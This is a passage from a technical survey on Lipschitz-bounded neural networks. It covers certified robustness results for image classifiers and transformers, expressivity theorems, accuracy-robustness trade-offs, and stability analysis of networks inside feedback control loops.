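where p is the correct class's probability after the offset and the temperature T. The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks the loss for images that are already safe. With β = 2, an image with p = 0.5 contributes about 160 times as much as one with p = 0.9, compared with about 7 times under ordinary cross-entropy.

On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the margin reward added and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii varied more with the margin reward (variance 0.100) than with logit annealing (0.080). This fits the argument that the margin reward puts too much emphasis on images that are already safe.

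LipNeXt uses the EMMA loss. Like GloRo, EMMA raises the scores of rival classes by an amount that depends on the desired radius, but EMMA adjusts that amount for each image so that training focuses on the rival classes that are close to having the highest score.

### Results on image classifiers

Papers in this area usually report radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Within a radius of 0.141, one colour value of one pixel can change by 36 of its 255 levels. If the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each value can change by only about 0.65 levels.

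The following table compares networks on CIFAR-10. BRONet is the classifier that Lai and colleagues built from BRO layers. The results in the SLL row come from the corrected code.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.141 | Certified at 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
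| SLL | 236 million | No | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

AOL, from 2022, still has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.424 among the networks trained without generated images, but it also has the lowest clean accuracy. Its training loss favoured large margins, so part of the difference between the rows comes from the loss, not the layers.

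ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of photographs, is much harder. LiResNet is an earlier residual network from 2023 that controls its norms with a penalty.

| Network | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | 0.141 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 0.141 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 0.141 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
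| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 0.141 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for the two radii, so no single network achieves both sets of figures. At radius 1, the improvement over LiResNet is large, though LiResNet is about 40 times smaller. At radius 0.141, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt is only half a percentage point ahead of BRONet trained with generated images, and BRONet has 23 times fewer parameters. Hu and colleagues did not use generated images on ImageNet, where they might improve LipNeXt too.

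Most of BRONet's improvement over its LiResNet baseline on ImageNet came from the loss function. The baseline had 35.3% certified robust accuracy at a perturbation radius of 0.141. The logit annealing loss raised this by 1.3 percentage points, a length-preserving pooling layer then added 0.5, and BRO layers added another 0.5.

LipNeXt's most encouraging result is that larger models keep improving. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised certified robust accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers did not help further. The billion-parameter model takes 8.9 minutes per training pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, while the much smaller BRONet takes 10.5 minutes. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at relatively high precision, while LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit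 format with only two or three significant digits.

That format may also invalidate the certificates, which assume exact arithmetic. Murray showed that rounding can do this even in 32-bit arithmetic. In their October 2026 tutorial, Brau and colleagues list the reduced precision of LipNeXt, the newest classifier design they cover, among the open concerns.

### Transformers with an enforced bound

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so a transformer needs a new design before anyone can bound it. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, made four main changes:

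- They removed layer normalisation and the other devices that usually keep a transformer's internal values in range.
- They replaced each residual block x + φ(x) with a weighted average, (1 − 1/N)x + φ(x)/N for N layers, which is 1-Lipschitz if φ is.
- They divided attention's dot products by the dimension d instead of √d, which, with a further factor of 1/3, makes attention 1-Lipschitz for tokens of root-mean-square size at most 1.
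- They limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.

The optimiser affects how well the last step works. Muon, a recent optimiser, makes updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. Weight decay of strength λ first multiplies the weights by 1 − λη, so a weight matrix with spectral norm w has norm at most (1 − λη)w + η after the update. A norm that starts below 1/λ therefore never exceeds it. The more common optimiser AdamW gives no such guarantee, and in 2,400 training runs on small networks it generally needed a larger Lipschitz bound than Muon to reach the same loss.

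The next table shows results for models with 145 million parameters that predict the next token of internet text. The bound limits the ratio of the largest change in any token at the output to the largest change in any token at the input, with changes measured by root-mean-square size.

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
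| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| None (standard design) | None | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

Matching the standard model thus required four times as much data and a bound too large to certify anything. The bound grows this fast because a block with two matrices of norm 16 can amplify a change 256-fold, and these factors multiply across layers. The bound for attention also depends on how large its inputs can get, and that limit grows with depth. The true constant is probably far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no internal value of the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound exceeded 160, compared with a maximum of 148,480 in the standard model.

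A much smaller transformer, with 2 million parameters, reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a Lipschitz bound below 2. It had a lower loss than a larger published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

Even a small bound guarantees little when text changes, because words are discrete. Newhouse and colleagues limit each token's initial vector to a root-mean-square size of 1, so replacing one token with another can move the input by up to 2. A bound of 10 then allows the scores to move by up to 20 in root-mean-square size. Certificates would suit images better, because images can change by small amounts, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

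The clearer benefit so far is more stable training. The 145-million-parameter model diverged when it used the new attention and residual blocks without a limit on the weights. Adding the limit allowed it to train without layer normalisation, even though its linear layers computed in 8-bit arithmetic. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that the small internal values could make low-precision training easier, but they have not tested whether the stability persists in larger models.

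## What a Lipschitz bound costs in accuracy and expressive power

Even the best LipNeXt network certifies correct predictions for only 81.7% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 0.141. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of these images correctly, but without any robustness guarantee. Researchers have attributed the gap to limits on the functions that bounded networks can represent, to a conflict between accuracy and robustness, and to a shortage of parameters or training data.

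### Functions that bounded ReLU networks cannot represent

The two-neuron ReLU network for |x| has a product bound of 2, although its Lipschitz constant is 1. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) proved in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that no ReLU network for |x|, however deep, has a smaller product bound when each layer's gain is measured in the maximum norm.

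The proof adds the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope to the size of the slope at each far end. For a straight line of slope k, where k is positive, the total is 2k. ReLU never increases this total, and a linear layer multiplies it by at most the layer's norm, so a network with a product bound of k has a total of at most 2k. The slope of |x| changes by 2 and has size 1 at both ends, which gives a total of 4, so a network that computes |x| needs a product bound of at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine corners has a total of 20 and needs a product bound of at least 10, although its Lipschitz constant is still 1.

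Training under a product bound of 1 therefore produces flatter functions than a Lipschitz limit of 1 requires. Halving the output weights of the two-neuron network satisfies the product bound, but the network then computes |x|/2 instead of |x|. If |x| is a classifier's score, this halves every certified radius.

Huster and colleagues extended their result to the Euclidean norm using an inequality that fails for some matrices. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) gave a separate proof for that case in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. They consider networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations are non-decreasing, 1-Lipschitz and applied to each neuron separately. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function. This is because no layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes backwards through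 the network, so every layer must preserve its length. ReLU preserves it only if every neuron the gradient reaches is active, and then the network is linear. Anil and colleagues saw the same effect in training. ReLU networks with bounded weights kept most of their neurons active and lost much of their ability to represent nonlinear functions.

One way to avoid the problem is to use a tighter bound. The semidefinite bound for the two-neuron network is exactly 1, so a network trained under that bound can represent |x|. Huster and colleagues tested a related method that bounds two layers together, and it certified more MNIST images than a penalty on the product bound did. But such methods are slow, so most researchers changed the layers instead.

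### Sorting and residual layers

The sorting activation MaxMin can represent |x| under a product bound of 1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin sorts it into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the output weights (1/√2, −1/√2) combine these into |x|. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of 1.

For the maximum norm, Anil and colleagues proved that networks with sorting activations and a limit of 1 on every layer's norm can come arbitrarily close to any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, as long as the inputs stay in a bounded region. The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem that applies to any family of 1-Lipschitz functions meeting two conditions. The family must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members, which sorting makes possible. It must also contain a function that takes any two given values at any two given points, provided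 the values differ by no more than the distance between the points.

The argument does not carry over to the Euclidean norm because it requires running two networks side by side on the same input. The maximum norm of their combined output is the larger of the two outputs' norms, so the pair is 1-Lipschitz if both networks are. Under the Euclidean norm, two copies of the same 1-Lipschitz network can have a combined Lipschitz constant of √2.

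Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, found a 1-Lipschitz function of one variable that no MaxMin network with Euclidean 1-Lipschitz layers can represent. Its slope is 1 below x = −1/2, −1 between −1/2 and 1/2, and 1 above 1/2. Over a long interval, its output rises almost as much as its input. In such networks, MaxMin can do no more than the absolute value, which folds the line so that both ends point the same way. The fold cancels the net rise in that neuron, and later 1-Lipschitz layers cannot restore it. In an experiment on the interval from −3 to 3, MaxMin networks could not fit the function even approximately. They proposed an activation with the same zigzag shape as the function, which can represent every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function of one variable. In image classification it was only competitive with MaxMin, so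 this gap in expressive power probably explains little of the lost accuracy.

Residual layers offer another solution. The convex potential layer with W = 1 and no bias computes −|x|. With W = −1, it computes

x + 2·ReLU(−x).

This 1-Lipschitz layer equals |x|, because its second term is zero for positive x and −2x for negative x. The theorem of Anil and colleagues does not apply to it, because the skip connection adds the input back after the activation.

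With two inputs and the weights (−1, 1)/√2, the same kind of layer turns (x, y) into (max(x, y), min(x, y)), so it can do everything MaxMin does. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) use this fact to prove a density theorem in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*. For any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0, some 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU network stays within ε of the function everywhere on that set. The network consists of a linear map, a chain of these residual layers and a weighted sum whose weight vector has Euclidean length 1. These networks can represent piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz functions exactly, because each such function is a maximum of minimums of linear pieces.

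The theorem requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but does not limit the norm of the first linear map, which can weaken certification. To compute the maximum of 100 linear pieces with slopes of length 1, the construction stacks all 100 in this map, whose spectral norm can then be as large as 10. In that case the product bound is also 10, and a certifier that uses it would report a tenth of the true radius. In practice, designers limit the norm of the first map to 1, and Murari and colleagues say that their theorem does not cover such networks.

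Their second theorem removes this problem by explicitly limiting every part of the network. The network needs a width of only d + 3 for d inputs, though its depth can be arbitrarily large. The extra linear maps between the residual layers are not all 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, so the proof has to bound the network as a whole. Both theorems concern a single output, which is enough for two classes. Murari and colleagues extend the first to several outputs, but do not guarantee that the approximating network is 1-Lipschitz.

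None of these density theorems limits the size of the network. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer, 2026) does so for pairwise sorting under maximum-norm limits. To approximate a function of q inputs with error ε, these networks need on the order of ε^(−q/α) parameters, where the smoothness α is roughly the number of bounded derivatives. With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, this is about 10¹⁰ parameters for α = 1 and 10⁵ for α = 2, ignoring constant factors. The Lipschitz bound stays fixed as the error shrinks.

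They also prove that such networks learn from noisy data at the best rate any method can achieve, up to logarithmic factors. The bound therefore barely reduces accuracy in this setting, but the best rate is slow. For α = 1 and ten inputs, halving the squared error takes about 64 times as much data.

### Accuracy depends on the margin the loss demands

A Lipschitz bound alone need not reduce accuracy. If an accurate network has a Lipschitz constant of 50, dividing its scores by 50 makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction or certified radius. In 2022 Louis Béthune and colleagues used this kind of argument to attribute the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to the loss, which determines how large a margin the network is trained to achieve.

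For example, suppose ten training images of class A lie at x = 1 and one image of class B lies at x = 0.8. The classifier has a 1-Lipschitz score f, positive for A and negative for B, and the loss is the sum of the amounts by which the images' scores fall short of a margin m on the correct side. Since f can change by at most 0.2 between the two positions, it cannot give both classes a margin above 0.1. For m = 0.1, f(x) = x − 0.9 gives all 11 images the required margin. For m = 1, the loss is smallest when f is 1 at the class A images and 0.8 at the class B image. The classifier then gets the class B image wrong, but the certified radius of the other ten rises from 0.1 to 1.

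LipNeXt shows the same trade-off on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues set the largest radius in the training loss to 1.5 times the radius they wanted to certify. Training for a radius of 1 instead of 0.141 lowered the clean accuracy of the 2-billion-parameter network by 16 percentage points.

Images of different classes are not close enough together to make this trade-off unavoidable. Huster and colleagues found that the Euclidean distance from an image to the nearest image of another class is at least 4.58 for 95% of CIFAR-10 images and at least 4.06 for 95% of MNIST images. They then constructed a function that is 1 at every training image of one class and −1 at every image of the other, and that falls linearly to zero over a distance of 2.29. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.44, and it classifies those CIFAR-10 images correctly with a radius of 2.29, more than five times the largest radius in the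 usual tables.

Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues also argued in 2020 that an accurate and locally Lipschitz classifier exists for CIFAR-10, because the closest images of different classes were about 0.21 apart in the maximum norm, nearly seven times the usual test radius of 8/255. They argued that training methods fail to find such a classifier because the resulting networks are not smooth enough or generalise poorly. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a neural network can classify a whole training set correctly without adversarial examples.

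### A robust classifier can exist and still be unlearnable

Huster and colleagues' function is of little use on new images because it is zero, and so makes no prediction, for any image more than 2.29 away from every training image. They acknowledged that it would probably generalise poorly and used it only to show that a Lipschitz bound does not rule out robust classification.

Prach and Lampert (2024) proved in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that learning a robust classifier can be practically impossible even when one exists and an accurate classifier is easy to learn. In their construction, each input has d − 1 large coordinates, each randomly 1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate equal to δ times the input's label. An unknown rule φ determines the label, 1 or −1, from the large coordinates.

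An ordinary learner can get every label right from the sign of the tiny coordinate. But a perturbation of size δ sets that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to apply the rule φ. Such a classifier exists, because no perturbation smaller than 1 can change the sign of a large coordinate. If every rule φ is equally likely, however, the labels of some patterns give no information about the labels of the others. With 50,000 training examples, Prach and Lampert would choose d = 23, which gives about 4.2 million patterns. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and the learner has to guess the rest, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%.

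If a classifier with maximum-norm radius δ exists for d inputs between 0 and 1, then 37·⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples are enough to reach 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2 by copying the label of the nearest example. For δ = 0.1 and ten inputs, this upper limit is 370 billion examples.

Real labels are not random functions of the pixels, so the theorem doesn't show that CIFAR-10 is this hard. But Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same structure in its images. When they projected the images onto directions that contain only a tiny share of the variation, ordinary networks could still classify them well. A small perturbation can erase the information in those directions, so a robust classifier has to learn from the remaining information, which is harder.

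### Parameters and data

In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits noisy training data. With n training examples, d input dimensions and p parameters, the bound is roughly

L ≥ √(nd/p),

up to constant and logarithmic factors. They assume that the labels contain noise and that the model fits them more closely than the noise level. The model's output must depend smoothly on its parameters, which must have a bounded size. The inputs, scaled to a length of about 1, must come from a distribution on which every Lipschitz function is nearly constant, such as a high-dimensional Gaussian, or from a mixture of a limited number of such distributions.

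The proof relies mainly on the last assumption. On such inputs, an L-Lipschitz function typically varies by only about L/√d, so the chance that one fixed function matches the noise in n labels is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about e^p essentially different functions. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. A model with 50,000 parameters, one per image, would need a Lipschitz constant of about 55. If its scores are 1 and −1, its certified radius would be about 2% of an image's length. Reducing the constant to 1 would take about 154 million parameters. These numbers are a rough guide, because the formula leaves out constants and real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels.

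Prach and Lampert (2023) object that results of this kind concern models that fit the noise in their training data, whereas what matters is accuracy on new images. The bound does not apply to a model that ignores the noise. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect small networks to fit their training data in a fragile way, but it does not show that large networks will be robust.

Opinion on whether bounded networks are too weak has shifted. In 2018 Huster and colleagues found that certificates were about equally good on training and validation images, and that larger networks barely improved them, which suggests underfitting. Prach and Lampert still thought in 2023 that fitting the training data was usually harder than generalising. Their later paper instead reports that robust architectures can fit the training images robustly but fail to generalise. The later networks had better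 layers and trained for much longer, usually 3,000 passes through the data, so both observations may be correct for the networks available at the time.

LipNeXt's results also suggest that training data is the limiting factor. Without generated images, enlarging the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0%, but lowered certified robust accuracy at radius 0.424 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small data set. Adding generated images raised the larger network's certified robust accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2% at radius 0.141 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at radius 0.424.

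Prach and Lampert measured how certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with the size of the training set. According to Brau and colleagues, the growth is logarithmic, and each doubling of the training set adds about 5 percentage points. At that rate, a gain of 20 points requires 16 times as much data, or 800,000 images instead of 50,000. Generated images can supply some of the extra data, but they probably help less than new photographs, since the program that generates them was trained on existing ones.

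### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a strong search finds no adversarial example. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified robust accuracy, which can be too low, and its accuracy under attack, which can be too high because the search may miss some adversarial examples.

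The best certified accuracy of Lipschitz-bounded networks is well below the best accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack. Adversarial training searches for adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Using this method, Zekai Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 about 85% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 0.502. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.424, and its certified accuracy cannot be higher at 0.502, so the gap is at least 29 percentage points.

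The gap is similar in the maximum norm. At a radius of 8/255, the best accuracy under attack that Brau and colleagues cite is 74%. A sorting network that Bohang Zhang and colleagues designed for this norm in 2022 had a certified accuracy of about 40%. Its accuracy under attack was only one or two points higher, so its certificates were nearly exact. Most of the gap therefore arose because the network was less robust than the best adversarially trained ones.

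Some of the difference may come from data and computation. The network with 74% accuracy was trained on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers estimated that accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations. Adversarial training is therefore also far from solving the problem, and its results don't guarantee that a better search would fail to find more inputs that fool the network.

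In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used randomized smoothing with large pretrained models to certify about 54% of ImageNet test images at radius 1, compared with 22.4% for the largest LipNeXt. Avoiding the repeated sampling that smoothing requires currently lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet at this radius by more than 30 percentage points.

### Changes outside the ball

A certificate covers only a ball around an image. Many harmless changes to an image are much larger than the certified radii reported so far, which are between 0.141 and 1 for most of these classifiers.

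| Change, with values from 0 to 1 | Euclidean length |
|---|---|
| Move a white stroke, 20 pixels tall and 2 wide, sideways by one pixel | 6.3 |
| Turn a black 5-by-5 patch of a CIFAR-10 image white | 8.7 |
| Brighten every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05 | 2.8 |
| Change every value of a 224-by-224 colour photograph by 1/255 | 1.5 |

Larger balls would not solve this, because moving the stroke changes the image more in Euclidean distance than some changes from one digit to another. About 5% of MNIST images have an image of a different digit within a distance of 4.06. A classifier that kept its prediction throughout a ball of radius 6.3 around each image, enough to include the moved stroke, would have to get some of these images wrong.

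The last row of the table also shows why Euclidean certificates guarantee little in the maximum norm when the dimension is high. For a CIFAR-10 image, a Euclidean radius of 0.424 converts to a maximum-norm radius of 0.0077, or about 2 of the 255 brightness levels. For the ImageNet photograph, a radius of 1 converts to 0.0026, which is less than one level, so the certificate does not cover a change of one level in every value.

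A Lipschitz bound can still help with rotations if the certifier measures the change by its angle. Suppose that rotating an image changes it by at most 20 per radian in Euclidean length. The scores of a 1-Lipschitz network then change by at most 20 per radian, and a margin of 0.6 certifies rotations of up to 0.6/(20√2) = 0.021 radians, or 1.2 degrees, in either direction. The certifier can cover a wider range by evaluating the network every 2.4 degrees, provided that the margin is at least 0.6 and the predicted class is the same each time. Covering rotations of up to 30 degrees either way takes 25 evaluations. This is practical because a rotation has only one parameter, but a patch with 75 freely chosen colour values has far too many combinations to check this way.

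Text consists of discrete words, so it needs a different distance. Brau and colleagues note that the certificate theorem does not depend on images or on a particular norm. They describe work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that bounds the Lipschitz constant of each layer of a text classifier with respect to an extended edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements. One pass through the network then gives a number of edits up to which the prediction is certified not to change. The distance still treats all edits alike, although inserting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and correcting a typing error usually leaves it unchanged.

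## Neural networks inside feedback loops

The product bound covers only cascades. Some networks contain a feedback loop because a layer receives its own output, and a network that controls a physical system is part of a larger loop. The small-gain theorem applies literally to both kinds of loop, but its main weakness in both is that it does not account for the sign of the feedback.

### Equilibrium layers

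An equilibrium layer outputs the vector z that solves

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b),

where x is the input, W and U are weight matrices, b is a bias vector and σ is an activation with slopes between 0 and 1. The matrix W feeds the layer's output back into the layer.

If ‖W‖ < 1, the incremental small-gain theorem guarantees exactly one solution for every x. When the input changes by d, the output change q satisfies |q| ≤ ‖W‖|q| + ‖U‖|d|, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most ‖U‖/(1 − ‖W‖). For the layer z = ReLU(0.9z + x), this bound is 10, and the layer reaches it because z = 10x for positive x. With a weight of 2 instead of 0.9, the equation has two solutions for x = −1, z = 0 and z = 1, and none for x = 1.

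The layer z = ReLU(−5z + x) violates the condition but has no such problem. As z increases, the left side rises while the right side falls or stays constant, so the two are equal at exactly one value of z. This solution is x/6 for positive x and 0 otherwise, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 1/6. For x = 6 the solution is 1, but starting from 0 and repeatedly substituting z into the right side gives 6, 0, 6, 0 and so on, which never converges. Moving only a fifth of the way towards the new value at each step gives 1.2, 0.96, 1.008 and converges to 1.

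A weaker condition than ‖W‖ < 1 covers this layer. Suppose that qᵀ(I − W)q ≥ m|q|² for some m > 0 and every q. The slope inequality, summed over the neurons, states that qᵀ(Wq + Ud − q) ≥ 0. Together these give

m|q|² ≤ qᵀ(I − W)q ≤ qᵀUd ≤ |q|‖U‖|d|,

so the Lipschitz constant is at most ‖U‖/m. Setting d = 0 shows that no input has two solutions, and the theory of monotone operators guarantees that one exists. Winston and Kolter built equilibrium networks on this condition in 2020. For W = −5, m is 6 and the bound is exact. In general m can be at least 1 − ‖W‖ when ‖W‖ < 1, so the bound is never worse than the small-gain one.

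The condition can still fail for an ordinary feedforward network written as an equilibrium layer. If neuron 1 receives four times the output of neuron 2, and there are no other connections between them, then q = (1, 1) gives qᵀ(I − W)q = 2 − 4 = −2. Giving each neuron its own positive weight solves this, as it does in LipSDP. With weights 1 and 5, the quadratic form becomes

q₁² − 4q₁q₂ + 5q₂² = (q₁ − 2q₂)² + q₂²,

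which is positive unless q is zero.

Revay, Wang and Manchester used such weights in 2020 to construct equilibrium networks with a prescribed Lipschitz bound L. Let the network's output be Cz plus a constant, and let Λ be the diagonal matrix of neuron weights. The LipSDP condition is then

|Cq|² − L²|d|² + 2qᵀΛ(Wq + Ud − q) ≤ 0 for all d and q.

One way to satisfy it is to compute W from the other matrices:

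W = I − Λ⁻¹(½CᵀC + ΛUUᵀΛ/(2L²) + VᵀV + εI + S).

Here V is any matrix, S is any skew-symmetric matrix and ε is a small positive number. With this W, the left side of the condition equals −|UᵀΛq/L − Ld|² − 2|Vq|² − 2ε|q|², which is never positive. Training can therefore change C, U, V, S and the positive weights freely without breaking the bound.

### A small-gain test for a controller

Suppose a network measures the position of the mass on a spring from the earlier sections and applies a force to it. The gain from force to position is 5.03. If the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 0.15, the product of the two is at most 0.754, which is below 1, so the loop has finite incremental gain. If an outside force changes, the L2 norm of the resulting change in position is at most 5.03/(1 − 0.754), or about 20.4, times the L2 norm of the change in force.

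The same calculation covers errors in the observations. If the network receives y + n instead of the true position y, the position changes by at most 0.754/(1 − 0.754), or about 3.1, times the size of n, for any sequence of errors n. The network's own output changes by at most 0.15 times the size of the error in its input, so a small Lipschitz constant for the network does not imply a small one for the loop.

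The test allows only weak controllers, since the Lipschitz constant must stay below 0.199. A network that meets this limit can still fail the test if the bound on its constant is loose, for example if the true constant is 0.15 but the best available bound is 0.30. The test also cannot certify a controller that stabilises an unstable plant, because an unstable plant has infinite gain.

### Quadratic constraints on the activations

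The plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, where x⁺ is the next state, is unstable without control. A controller made of a single neuron, u = −tanh(x), stabilizes it only locally. Near zero the loop is approximately x⁺ = 0.2x, so the state converges quickly. But tanh never exceeds 1, and from x = 5.1 the next state is 5.12, so the state grows without limit. The useful question is therefore how large the region of attraction is, the set of starting states that converge to the equilibrium.

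The constraint that tanh(x)/x lies between 0 and 1 is too weak to settle this, because it allows a ratio of 0, which corresponds to no control at all. But for |x| ≤ r, the ratio lies between tanh(r)/r and 1. The state then shrinks at every step if 1.2 − tanh(r)/r < 1, which holds for every r below about 4.9995. This limit is also the true edge of the region of attraction, because there the control exactly balances the plant's growth.

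*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) extends this reasoning to multilayer networks that control linear plants with several states. The user chooses a box of allowed inputs to the first layer's activations, and the method derives an interval and a tighter sector for every neuron, much as Local-LipSDP does. A semidefinite program then searches for a matrix P and neuron weights such that V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*), where x* is the equilibrium, decreases at every step.

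The sectors are valid only while the neurons stay in their intervals, so the program also requires the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ 1 to fit inside the chosen box. Because V decreases, a trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid stays in it, so the sectors remain valid and the trajectory converges. The ellipsoid is therefore guaranteed to lie within the region of attraction. A larger box allows a larger ellipsoid but widens the sectors, which makes it harder to prove that V decreases.

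Yin and colleagues centre each sector on the neuron's value at the equilibrium, which lets them handle networks with biases. Their second theorem also covers unmodelled dynamics, delays and other uncertain parts of the plant, each described by its own IQC. It uses a further constraint that links an activation's values at successive time steps, as a Zames–Falb multiplier does. They apply the method to an inverted pendulum and to steering a vehicle with uncertain actuators. Hashemi and colleagues use the constraints behind Local-LipSDP to analyse a network that imitates a model predictive controller, which repeatedly optimises a plan over a short horizon.

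The idea of certifying a learning controller with IQCs predates this work. In 2001, Kretchmar, Anderson and colleagues treated both the activations and the changes in a network's weights during reinforcement learning as uncertain components. Their analysis gave a range of weights within which the loop stayed stable. They let the network learn freely inside that range, then computed a new one. In 2007, Anderson and colleagues extended the approach to recurrent networks, which have memory.

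The 2020 condition is harder to enforce during training than to check afterwards, because it is not convex when the weights and P are both unknown. In *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020) split each activation into a known linear part and a remainder in the sector from −1 to 1, which leads to a convex condition. Their training method balances accuracy in imitating an expert against the volume of the guaranteed region. To keep the equilibrium at zero, they set every bias to zero, which they admit is "arguably an underuse" of neural networks.

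### Training with a guaranteed margin

Aviation regulators require controllers to have stability margins. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, train recurrent networks that guarantee a disk margin, which covers simultaneous errors in gain and phase. In their experiment, the loop must stay stable when the control signal is multiplied by any complex number

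(1 + δ/2)/(1 − δ/2), with |δ| < 0.353.

This includes gains from 0.70 to 1.43 and phase shifts of up to 20 degrees.

The analysis treats δ as an unknown component, possibly nonlinear or time-varying, with a gain below 0.353. It combines the gain constraint on δ with sector constraints on the activations in one matrix inequality. After each reinforcement learning step, a semidefinite program checks whether the new controller satisfies the inequality. If it doesn't, the method moves the weights to a nearby point where the inequality holds.

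Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method on a cart that balances a flexible rod, where the highest possible reward was 4,000. Averaged over three training runs, two unconstrained networks earned about 3,000, the network with the guaranteed margin about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same margin about 1,500. Guaranteeing the margin therefore reduced the networks' reward by about a quarter, but the constrained network still earned about 50% more than the linear controller. The certificate applies to a simplified model with a rigid rod, so it covers the simulated flexible rod only if the difference between the two models lies within the disk, which the paper does not establish.

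### Recurrent networks that are stable for every parameter value

Checking or correcting a network after every training step takes time. An alternative is to choose a formula for the weights that makes every parameter value safe, as with 1-Lipschitz layers. For a network with memory, safety includes contraction, which means that two copies with different initial states and the same inputs converge exponentially:

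|x_t − x′_t| ≤ Kαᵗ|x₀ − x′₀|, with α < 1.

A recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which Revay, Wang and Manchester introduced in 2021, is a linear system in feedback with a layer of activations. Without biases, its state x, activation inputs v and activation outputs w obey

x⁺ = Ax + B₁w + B₂u, v = C₁x + D₁₁w + D₁₂u, w = σ(v).

The matrix D₁₁ makes the last two equations an equilibrium layer. Formulas similar to the one for W above give all the matrices in terms of free parameters, so the network is always contracting and satisfies a chosen Lipschitz bound from input signal to output signal. But the network has to solve the equilibrium equation at every time step.

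*R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) removes this step by setting D₁₁ to zero. To keep the model expressive, it replaces the single layer σ with a deep 1-Lipschitz network. The incremental small-gain theorem then guarantees contraction if the linear part from w to v is stable and has an H-infinity norm below 1.

With a single state, one can check by hand that their formula ensures this. Take any numbers b and c, and any p, q and r with |r| ≤ (p + q)/2. Set E = (p + q + b² + c²)/2 + ε and

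x⁺ = (r/E)x + (b/E)w, v = cx.

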